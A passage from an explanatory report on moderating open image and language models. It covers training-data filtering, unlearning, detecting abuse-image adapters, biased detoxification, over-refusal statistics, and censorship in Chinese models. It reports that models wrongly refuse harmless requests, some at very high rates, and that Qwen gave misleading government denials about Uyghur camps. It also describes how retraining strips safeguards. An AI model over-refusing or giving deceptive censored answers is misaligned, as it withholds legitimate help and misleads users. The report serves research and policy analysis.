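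The longest run they showed was 2,500 steps, so we can't tell from this experiment when the protection would fail. They used only 40 pornographic pictures, half for the defence and half for the attack, and a real attacker could easily collect more. Their test on Van Gogh's style was less reassuring. The protected model produced nothing like his style until about step 600, then began to copy the training pictures, though it still could not produce a cat in his style. The method also handles only one subject at a time, and it can spoil harmless pictures that look similar to the unwanted ones.

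Kamachee and colleagues consider most current unlearning methods brittle. They expect the same techniques to work on video models, but most research so far has been on still images.

### Filtering text before training

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of erasure, because the model never learns the material. But Casper and colleagues point out that developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the whole model again.

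The best evidence that filtering can last comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment behind Casper's claim of a tenfold improvement. They wanted a language model that knew nothing about the biology relevant to weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier to identify which ones were about dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to need the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

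The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list had flagged. Those documents made up about 8% of the main training set and included a lot of harmless biology. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, or about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Retraining on harmless text did not affect them, but it weakened the unlearning methods tested for comparison.

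O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 training steps is a lot, because someone who can run 100 can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They believe the real obstacle is finding good text to train on, since the biology texts and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt. Adding unlearning prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and pasted information together.

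Filtering does not always work this well, even for biology. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that developers disclose too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

If scarce training material is what makes filtering last, the outlook for offensive outputs is worse. Pornography and racist posts are both abundant.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

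The gap between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 is the nearest thing to a real-world test of image filtering. Besides counting sexually tagged models on Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for sexual content and compared the number of sexual models with the number of ordinary ones:

| Version | Released | Adult content in training data | Search results for sexual content | Sexually tagged models | Sexual models per ordinary model |
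|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | From August 2022 | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | From November 2022 | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The search results add up three search terms. Civitai displays at most 100,000 results for each, so the two large totals are minimums.

Between versions 1 and 2, the number of sexually tagged models fell by a factor of about 200. Part of this drop may not be due to the filter, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. Dividing the number of sexual models by the ratio in the last column gives roughly 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, a fall by a factor of about 80. If general unpopularity were the only cause, the ratio would have stayed at 0.49, and people would have made about 460 sexual models from version 2 instead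 of 186. By this estimate, the drop specific to sexual content was a factor of about 2.5.

This probably understates the filter's effect, because the filter was one reason version 2 was unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW [not safe for work] content". People who left for that reason moved their ordinary projects elsewhere too. But users also complained that version 2 was bad at imitating artists, which removing adult pictures would hardly explain. It also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts, and worked at a higher resolution. Either change could have put people off.

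SDXL was also a new design, and sexual use returned immediately, so a new design does not by itself drive such users away. This fits Kamachee and colleagues' view that a user backlash led Stability AI to train on sexual material again. However, the company's technical report did not discuss the subject, and the inference rests partly on the surge in sexual use that it is supposed to explain.

Users could also stay with version 1. The figures therefore show that most people choose an unfiltered model over a filtered one of similar quality, but not how many would have retrained version 2 if they had had no alternative.

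Alibaba's Wan 2.x became the leading open model for explicit video despite its reported filtering. No other open video model was nearly as popular on Civitai, so users may have had more reason to retrain Wan than to switch to a rival.

### What a better image filter could achieve

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a stricter filter would not solve the problem. A model can combine lawful pictures of children with adult sexual content, so a developer has to filter out at least one of the two. The researchers tested removing pictures of children, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

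They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them but also flagged 35% of the pictures that contained no child. Missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in the collections of billions of images that companies use. Filtering a set of 34 million images took eight high-end processors nine days, using a method that needed less computation than the most accurate one for that set. Two billion images would take roughly sixty times as much computation.

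They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered pictures. For legal and ethical reasons they could not test for abuse images, so they asked for a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the number of attempts someone needs for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.95.

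Without any retraining, the filtered models needed 12 attempts in one case and 9 in the other, so between a fifth and a third of attempts worked. Filtering made the people in the pictures look about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. But after brief retraining, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

One experiment tested what a perfect filter could do by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt produced the character. After retraining on 200 pictures, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

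Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children offers "no protection to open-weight models", because their standard is that adapting an open model for abuse should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Probably no existing safeguard meets that standard, though filtering can still reduce harm. They also removed children and left adult nudity, whereas Stability AI did the reverse. A model trained without nudity might be harder to misuse, but the Pokémon test suggests that retraining could add nudity too. Even without retraining, other researchers got sexually explicit images from Stable Diffusion 2.

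An image filter thus seems to give much less lasting protection than the filter O'Brien and colleagues used on biology texts. An image model can learn what something looks like from a few pictures, but a working knowledge of virology takes a great many documents. The kinds of model also differ, and nobody has run the same test on both.

### Checking for illegal abilities without making illegal images

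A developer cannot stop someone from adding back what a filter removed, but a host may be able to detect the result, which people usually share as an adapter. The obvious way to check an adapter is to run it and look at the images it generates. Testing for CSAM this way is a crime in the United States whatever the tester's intentions, so hosts have had to rely on descriptions, example images and complaints.

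Uploaders' descriptions of image adapters are not much help, because uploaders can write whatever they like and often leave out details. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected information on 63,288 adapters from a large hosting site. Only about a fifth came with a detailed record of how their makers had trained them.

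In July 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the child protection charity Thorn publicised a method that produces no pictures. Vinith Suriyakumar, who led the work, said in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that the lack of any lawful test had been "a huge blind spot". The technical account is Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, and the method works like this:

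1. The auditor attaches the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt. Image models normally start from such noise and turn it into a picture over many steps.
2. At each step, the auditor records the activity in some of the model's inner layers. The result never goes through the final stage that would turn it into an image.
3. The auditor repeats this with many noise patterns and averages the records. If *H*<sub>*t*</sub>(*ν*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the activity at step *t* for noise pattern *ν*<sub>*j*</sub>, the average over *m* patterns and *T* steps is

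   Φ = (1/*mT*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *H*<sub>*t*</sub>(*ν*<sub>*j*</sub>).

4. A classifier that has learned from adapters of known purpose compares this average with theirs and predicts what the new adapter is for.

The researchers tested the method on 126 adapters that people had made for generating CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The adapters stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The method identified all 126. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev, where security restrictions limited the test to four noise patterns instead of 512. It also flagged a few per cent of the adapters for adult pornography, but some of those flags may be correct, because the adapters' makers could have included abuse images in the training data.

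A perfect score on so few examples is not conclusive, because a method that misses one harmful adapter in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. False alarms also add up on a large site. If a host screened 100,000 harmless adapters, a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 1,000, and its staff could not sort them out by looking at the output. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups can be told apart, and do not claim near-perfect detection in everyday use.

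The researchers also examined what their classifier was responding to. On Civitai, people tend to make larger changes to a model when they train it for pornography than for other subjects, so a crude classifier can do well by measuring the size of the change. Anyone could defeat such a classifier by rescaling the weights. When the researchers rescaled the weights of their test adapters, a method that read the raw weights became clearly less accurate, while theirs did not.

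The test applies to adapters trained directly on abuse images. It does not cover abilities that arise from combining adapters, and the researchers have not shown that it works on a complete base model, so developers cannot yet use it to certify a new model before release.

Africa and colleagues propose a check that takes even less computing because it does not run the model. An adapter changes a layer of the base model by adding a grid of numbers to its weights. For each of several layers, they calculate the direction in which this grid pushes the layer's output most strongly, then give the combined directions to a simple classifier. The classifier could tell whether someone had trained an adapter on the faces of children, adolescents or adults, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They tested only harmless adapters, so its accuracy on real abuse adapters is unknown.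 Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, suggest combining several checks of this kind, but leave the experiments to future work.

Hosts could run such checks on every upload before anyone downloads it. They cannot check adapters that offenders exchange privately.

### Why hateful text is harder

Filtering out hateful text is harder than filtering out sexual pictures, because nudity is usually visible in the picture, while hatred depends on context. Some of the most contemptuous writing contains no slurs. A filter strict enough to catch most hatred will also remove much of what people have written against hatred.

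Maini and colleagues tried to remove the hatred from web text while keeping the information. They scored the text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages with explanations and context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and marked harmful text with a special label so that the model could learn to steer away from it. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in 8.4% of attempts to get them, compared with 38.8% for a model trained in the standard way. It also refused somewhat more legitimate requests.

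That is a large improvement for people who use the model as supplied. But when O'Brien and colleagues retrained versions of a filtered model from this project to behave harmfully, those versions did not consistently resist the retraining better than unfiltered models did.

Some toxic training data may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from the 4chan board that Kilcher had used. They then applied several methods to reduce the models' toxicity. The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training text was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

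| Treatment after training | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues think it works better on the second model because that model has a clearer concept of toxicity. A model that has seen few toxic examples tends to mix the concept up with unrelated ones, so steering away from toxicity disturbs those too. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering helped most when toxic text made up around 10% of the training data, and helped less when there was more.

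This is a good argument against filtering for a company that runs its own model, but it is less helpful for an open one. Steering happens while the model runs, so a person at home can leave it out, and training on preferred answers is as easy to undo as other refusal training. Someone who removes both is left with the more toxic of the two models. Li and colleagues tested attacks that used hostile prompts, but did not test whether the benefit survives retraining.

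O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference between biology and toxicity with a hypothesis that fits the results so far. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small part of its training text, so removing that part leaves a gap in what the model learns. Toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without having learned any particular fact.

Sexual imagery probably lies somewhere in between. An image model has to learn what a naked body looks like, and a developer can remove most of the pictures that would teach it, though a user can later train the model on such pictures. Hateful text doesn't depend on comparable material that a developer could remove. A racist insult can consist of an ordinary word for a group of people and an ordinary word of contempt, and a language model that hadn't learned such words would be of little use.

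## What moderation inside the model blocks by mistake

If a limit in the weights is hard to remove, its mistakes are hard to remove too. A moderation system makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate request or throws out a harmless text, and a false negative when it lets a harmful request or text through. With a given classifier, a developer who reduces one kind of mistake usually has to accept more of the other.

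### How often a block is correct

Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad requests and lets through 95% of legitimate ones. The share of its blocks that are correct depends on who uses the service. The table covers 10,000 requests to each of two hypothetical services. One is a general writing assistant, where 1% of requests are bad, and the other is an app with many abusers, where 61% are.

| Out of 10,000 requests | Writing assistant (1% bad) | App with many abusers (61% bad) |
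|---|---|---|
| Bad requests that the filter blocks | 95 | 5,795 |
| Bad requests that it misses | 5 | 305 |
| Legitimate requests that it blocks | 495 | 195 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 97% |

In general, if a share *b* of requests is bad, the share of blocks that are correct is

0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

The filter refuses one legitimate request in twenty in both places, but in the writing assistant about five blocks out of six are mistakes. That may still be worth it if the harm is serious. Let *H* again be the damage from a harmful answer and *R* the cost of a wrong refusal. The filter does less damage than having no filter if

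0.95*bH* > 0.05(1 − *b*)*R*.

Moderation inside the model is worthwhile in the writing assistant only if a harmful answer is more than five times as bad as a wrong refusal, while in the other app a harmful answer only has to be about a thirtieth as bad.

A company that runs a service can estimate *b* from its own users and make its filter stricter or looser. The developer of an open model has to set its strictness before anyone has used it, and the same weights may end up in both services. One fixed rule in the weights therefore cannot suit every deployment, and some relevant context also never reaches the model.

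### Who bears the mistakes

False positives affect some groups more than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making the language model GPT-2 less toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets. One method roughly doubled perplexity on tweets in the English associated with white Americans, but more than quadrupled it on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification also did more damage to the model's handling of African American English, and the gap grew as the researchers strengthened the detoxification.

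They traced the problem to the examples used to teach the methods what toxicity is. People who label comments often mistake an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness, and many comments that really are toxic mention minorities. A classifier trained on these examples learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity.

Filtering the training data had a similar effect. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed web documents with high toxicity scores and trained models on the rest. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model was much less toxic, but it predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for African American English than for white Americans' English. Of the outputs that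 the scoring system still rated as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay". Human judges found most of the highest-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models harmless. Welbl and colleagues thought less biased classifiers might avoid this trade-off.

Later audits suggest the filters have not improved enough. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 automatic filters for training text and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filtering methods they described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups that face discrimination appear less often in the data.

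Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four such filters with three open safety classifiers. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of those about transgender people and 22% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 30% of those about women and 19% of those about men. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept about nine in ten of those the systems marked for removal. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this is not a general error rate. The systems also often missed explicit hate speech, so loosening them would not be a complete solution.

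Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open chat models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the instruction was instead written in African American or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, though the answers were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves with a model's help, so real speakers might get different results. Still, the models seem to have reacted more to explicit statements of identity than to signs of it in a person's speech.

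Removing safeguards does not make a model treat dialects equally. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards. Both adjusted the reading level of their explanations to the user's dialect, and the version without safeguards did so more.

### Over-refusal in open models

Some older open models refused many harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to rate how offensive a text was while playing a person of a given race, religion, gender or disability, a normal task for researchers and moderators. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

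| Family | Earlier model | Refusals | Later model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3% | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 7B | 0.2% | Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% |

Meta and Alibaba had almost eliminated mistaken refusals, while Google had made the problem worse. Models refused more often when playing a Black, white, Muslim or transgender person than when playing a Christian or an able-bodied one. But Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that the model and task mattered more than the persona.

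They counted refusals by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry", which can give the wrong count. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but judging whole answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Errors of this size would not explain a fall from 87% to almost nothing.

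Newer models can still wrongly refuse requests that contain hateful text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models, seven of them open, on rewriting hate speech politely without changing its meaning, a task moderators might find useful. The models wrongly refused between 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the set of texts. These figures include answers that did the task but added a moral lecture, so outright refusals were rarer.

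Im and colleagues measured which subjects set off refusals by dividing each subject's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts. A ratio above 1 means the models refused texts on that subject disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Swear words mattered less. In the set with the most refusals, only about a fifth of the refused texts contained any.

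Extra safety training can bring over-refusal back. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning for safety raised a model's complete refusals from 26% to 40% on harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. On a broader set of harmless prompts, refusals rose from 3% to 12%. The paper's proposed method led to fewer complete refusals than ordinary fine-tuning, but more than the original model gave. Developers may be able to limit over-refusal by changing how they write the example refusals used in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that such changes, meant to reduce false refusals, barely affected general ability.

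Open models can refuse far less often than closed ones. On prompts about biological research, *RefusalBench* (2026) measured refusal rates of 0% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.6% for Mistral Large 3, both open, and 97% for the closed Claude Opus 4.7. Claude refused 92% even of the benign prompts. When the same prompts were framed differently, both open models refused more than 30% of them. These prompts were about biology rather than offensive text, but the results show how much refusals can depend on the way a request is presented.

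### The same question in German and Zulu

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues at a security conference in February 2026, is the largest comparison across languages. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, which they wrote and translated into 13 languages. The prompts covered politics, religion, sexuality, hate and general dangers such as bomb-making. The researchers ran the open models on their own machines and reached the closed ones through connections in up to 12 countries. They used one of Hartford's models without refusals as a baseline.

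They distinguished hard moderation, an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasion, heavy disclaimers and false information. Models moderated 53% of hate speech, 42% of sexual content, 17% of political statements and 13% of religious ones. Nearly all the moderation of hate speech was soft, with outright refusals in only 8.5% of cases.

These rates don't measure over-refusal, because many of the prompts deserved a refusal and the researchers defined soft moderation very broadly. When a model answered a claim that gay people are a burden on society by disagreeing and defending equality, they counted that as moderation, though many people would call it a good answer.

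The differences between languages are more informative, because the prompts had the same meaning. Models softly moderated 24.9% of Zulu prompts and 14.3% of German ones. German had the highest rate of outright refusal, 13.3%, but counting both, models still moderated more Zulu prompts than German ones, 34% against 28%. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models respond more cautiously in Zulu because their training data contained little of it. Part of the gap could also come from the translations, although native speakers had checked them, or from the programs that classified the answers.

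Separate safety classifiers have trouble with African languages too. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that they refused too much, missed harm, and did worse than general-purpose models. A deployer in South Africa that replaced a model's own refusals with one of these classifiers might therefore gain little.

### Which layer refuses

When a chatbot refuses, the user can seldom tell whether the model's weights or something around them caused the refusal. Many of the same researchers tried to separate the two in *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the public websites and the APIs that software developers use, then compared each pair of answers.

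They concluded that the websites were stricter. One judge, GPT-4o, rated the website's answer as more moderated for 18 of the 100 statements with each model, and the direct answer as more moderated for 9 with Gemini and 13 with ChatGPT. Another judge, Claude Haiku, found a far larger gap, but the two human judges found hardly any. With Gemini, they rated the website as stricter for 6 statements and the direct connection for 4. With ChatGPT, the counts were 3 and 1.

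If both routes use the same weights, any difference must come from what the company adds, such as hidden instructions, filters or settings. The researchers could not inspect either service to check. The human judgements suggest that these additions changed little for most of the statements, and that most of the moderation therefore came from the weights or from filters common to both routes.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* separates the filter's mistakes from the model's more directly. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter thus caused almost three quarters of the over-refusal. Moving moderation out of the weights does not by itself reduce mistakes, although a company can correct a filter without retraining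 its model.

DeepSeek V3 allows another comparison because it is available both as a download and as an online service. In their study of 15 models, Lipphardt and colleagues found soft moderation in 26.8% of the online answers and 23.2% of the answers from the copy on their own machines. (The paper's abstract has this comparison the wrong way round.) Outright refusals were about equally common in both. Most of DeepSeek's moderation therefore seems to be in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too.

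### Political censorship in the weights

A developer can use the same refusal training to teach a model to decline requests for racist jokes or questions about a massacre. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier from Alibaba, covers both kinds of subject. Stranisci and colleagues ran it on sentences that all four of their filters had let through. Politically sensitive topics accounted for 23% of its flags, more than sexual content. All three classifiers they tested, including the American one, also flagged a partisan attack on the Democrats' asylum policy that one of the students wanted to keep as a political opinion.

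Lipphardt and colleagues found that Chinese models moderated political and religious statements more than other models did. On statements about China, the three Chinese models they downloaded and ran themselves moderated 36%, compared with 22% for the other downloaded models. On statements about religion in China, DeepSeek's online service moderated 41%, its downloaded copy about 24%, and GPT-4o mini under 2%.

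Censorship can take the form of a misleading answer instead of a refusal. When the researchers asked Qwen 3 about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, it replied that the Chinese government had always pursued religious freedom, and it repeated the government's denial that there had been re-education camps. A user who knows nothing about the subject would notice a refusal but could easily believe this answer.

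Counts of refusals can make a model look less censored than it is. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek R1, also tested its 10,030 prompts on QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. QwQ clearly refused only 13 of them, mostly prompts about the Tiananmen Square killings. This shows that Chinese developers differ in how much they make their models refuse, but the count doesn't measure whether QwQ's other answers were accurate.

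A study can also overcount refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, and that two Russian models refused very often in Russian. But it sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model said it did not know the person, which may have been true.

Open weights offer a remedy that closed models do not. Researchers can run a downloaded model on their own machines, ask it thousands of questions and publish what they find, and the company cannot quietly change the copy they tested. People who dislike the results can retrain it. Refusal training is easy to undo, which helps dissidents but also makes abuse harder to stop.

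This remedy has limits. Nobody can read a list of banned subjects off the weights, so testers have to guess what to ask. False answers are harder to find than refusals. If a developer removed a subject from the training data, someone has to supply the missing facts. Most people also use models without modifying them, and a student using a homework app built on Qwen may not know which model it runs on.

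If researchers find a way to make limits on abuse images survive retraining, a government could demand equally durable limits on criticism of its leaders.

### Would narrow limits cost much?

Defenders of moderation inside the model can reply that most of these failures involve broad categories such as toxicity, politics or sex, and that developers could limit it to CSAM and sexual images of real people, where few legitimate users would lose anything. This is persuasive about what the limits are meant to forbid, but how much else they block by mistake depends on how a developer enforces them.

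Even a filter with a narrow definition of what to block can stop many legitimate requests. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one in 10,000 requests to a general image model seeks CSAM. In a million requests, a filter with the 95% accuracy used above would stop 95 of the 100 that seek CSAM and wrongly block about 50,000 others. If it let through 99.9% of legitimate requests instead, it would wrongly block about 1,000. Many people would accept 1,000 or even 50,000 wrongly blocked requests to prevent such serious harm, but the developer needs a very accurate classifier to keep the number low.

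Chat models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four closed models in nine languages, and GPT-4o, which refused most often, did so in 0.44% of cases overall and 2% in Zulu. Training-data filters handle medical text less well. One that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, though an annotator wanted to keep the sentence for people with the condition. Image models pose a harder problem, because a paediatric textbook may need a non-sexual drawing of a naked child with a rash, and a filter for children and bare skin would remove it.

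How much the limit restricts artists depends on whether it covers only real people or all nudity. A model that refuses only to undress people in photographs can still make a painter an invented nude in the style of Titian. It does restrict a cartoonist who wants to show a president naked, which can be lawful satire, but the loss is small because the cartoonist can still draw the picture by hand.

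Consensual adult work is the clearest legitimate use that a limit on depicting real people would block. A performer may want sexual pictures of herself to sell, but the model cannot check that she is the person in the photograph. A deployer could check her identity and record her consent, which is a good reason to let a specialist service do what the general model refuses. However, a deployer using an open model would have to undo the developer's limit to offer that service.

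Text about sex work is harder to judge. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. They wanted to remove an advertisement for webcam performers but keep one for call girls in Hyderabad. All three safety classifiers flagged both. A developer is unlikely to write a clear rule for separating such sentences if two people working together cannot.

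The defenders' reply therefore works best for refusals, which a developer can aim at a specific request, such as undressing the person in an uploaded photograph. Refusals are also the easiest limits for users to remove. Filtering the training data lasts somewhat longer but also removes lawful pictures, as it did at Black Forest Labs. A developer that tries harder to make a narrow limit last is likely to remove more lawful material.

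## How well hosts, deployers and content platforms moderate in practice

A filter outside a model's weights is easier to correct than a limit inside them, but someone has to install it. Hardly any browser demos on Hugging Face had one by the summer of 2026.

### An audit of Hugging Face's demos

Hugging Face hosts demos called Spaces, which are small programs that users build around a model and publish. Visitors can run them for free without installing anything. In July 2026 the site held about 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) studied Spaces for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, while the EU was preparing to ban apps that digitally undress people.

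An audit used a language model to read the source code of nearly 500 Hugging Face Spaces that produce images or video. They came from the most-liked Spaces on 25 June for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. Only 3%, or about 15, contained any check on the output, and most of those used the filter that came with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves refused. To test this, Bouchaud and Semenzin gave the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, with one plain request to show her topless. Seven of the nine complied, and the researchers did not try to get around refusals. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

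The language model may have misread some of the programs. It also looked only for moderation that a Space's author had written into the code, so it could have missed a filter on an outside server the Space relied on. The study excluded private and restricted-access Spaces. Its sample of popular Spaces doesn't represent all 1.5 million, but it covers the ones people are most likely to use.

### A week of requests

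To find out what people ask such tools to do, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and logged what visitors submitted. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

Bouchaud and Semenzin give two of their main results as shares of the sexual requests. The table converts them into shares of all requests.

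| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 5% |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, such as a celebrity. The rest seemed to be about ordinary people, although the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed a real person.

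Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, since they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But it may also be too high, because a visitor who got an error message might have reworded the request several times, and each version would have counted separately. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 submissions.

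Visitors to a little-known image editor are also unusual. People who want to remove the background from a holiday photograph can use Gemini or ChatGPT, so they have less reason to look elsewhere than people whom those services have refused. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what people want from image editors in general, but they suggest that unmoderated demos attract many of the requests that other services turn away.

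### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's own policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. The dispute is about enforcement.

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them. WIRED, which reported on the study, wrote that the company had not answered numerous questions about moderation. Some pages that promoted undressing services disappeared after the magazine got in touch, though it could not tell whether its questions were the reason.

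Hugging Face seems to have replied soon afterwards. On 30 July Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to its chief executive, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, and cited two of the company's statements from WIRED. In the first, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. In the second, it said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible.

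Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either measure and what had prevented it. She also asked how the company reviewed a Space before the public could use it, how many Spaces it had found that could make NCII, and how many of those it had removed. Her other questions were how a person shown in such an image could report the tool, and what part Hugging Face, the Space's author, the model's developer and any outside service each played in preventing misuse. She set a deadline of 20 August, and no reply appears to be public. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police portal for illegal online content and the media regulator.

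Hugging Face's technical objection has some merit. Each Space is a separate program whose author decides how it takes in a prompt and what it does with the result. One filter would not fit all of them, and an author could rewrite a program to avoid it. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could "easily" filter what goes in and out, but that seems too optimistic for 1.5 million different programs.

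A host can moderate popular programs without filtering every program, by testing them from the outside as a visitor would. In an update of 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that does this automatically and has found Spaces, the apps hosted on Hugging Face, that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. Hugging Face could test every popular image editor this way and withdraw free computing power from those that fail unless they add a filter. It could also supply a filter that is on by default and let developers of medical or art projects apply to turn it off.

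The company supplying the computing power can also moderate, as an earlier case at Civitai shows. OctoML generated the pictures that Civitai's users requested. It added a filter after an investigation found users seeking sexual images of children and of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. This was simpler than filtering Spaces because all the requests went through one generator.

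### Civitai's ban and the copies

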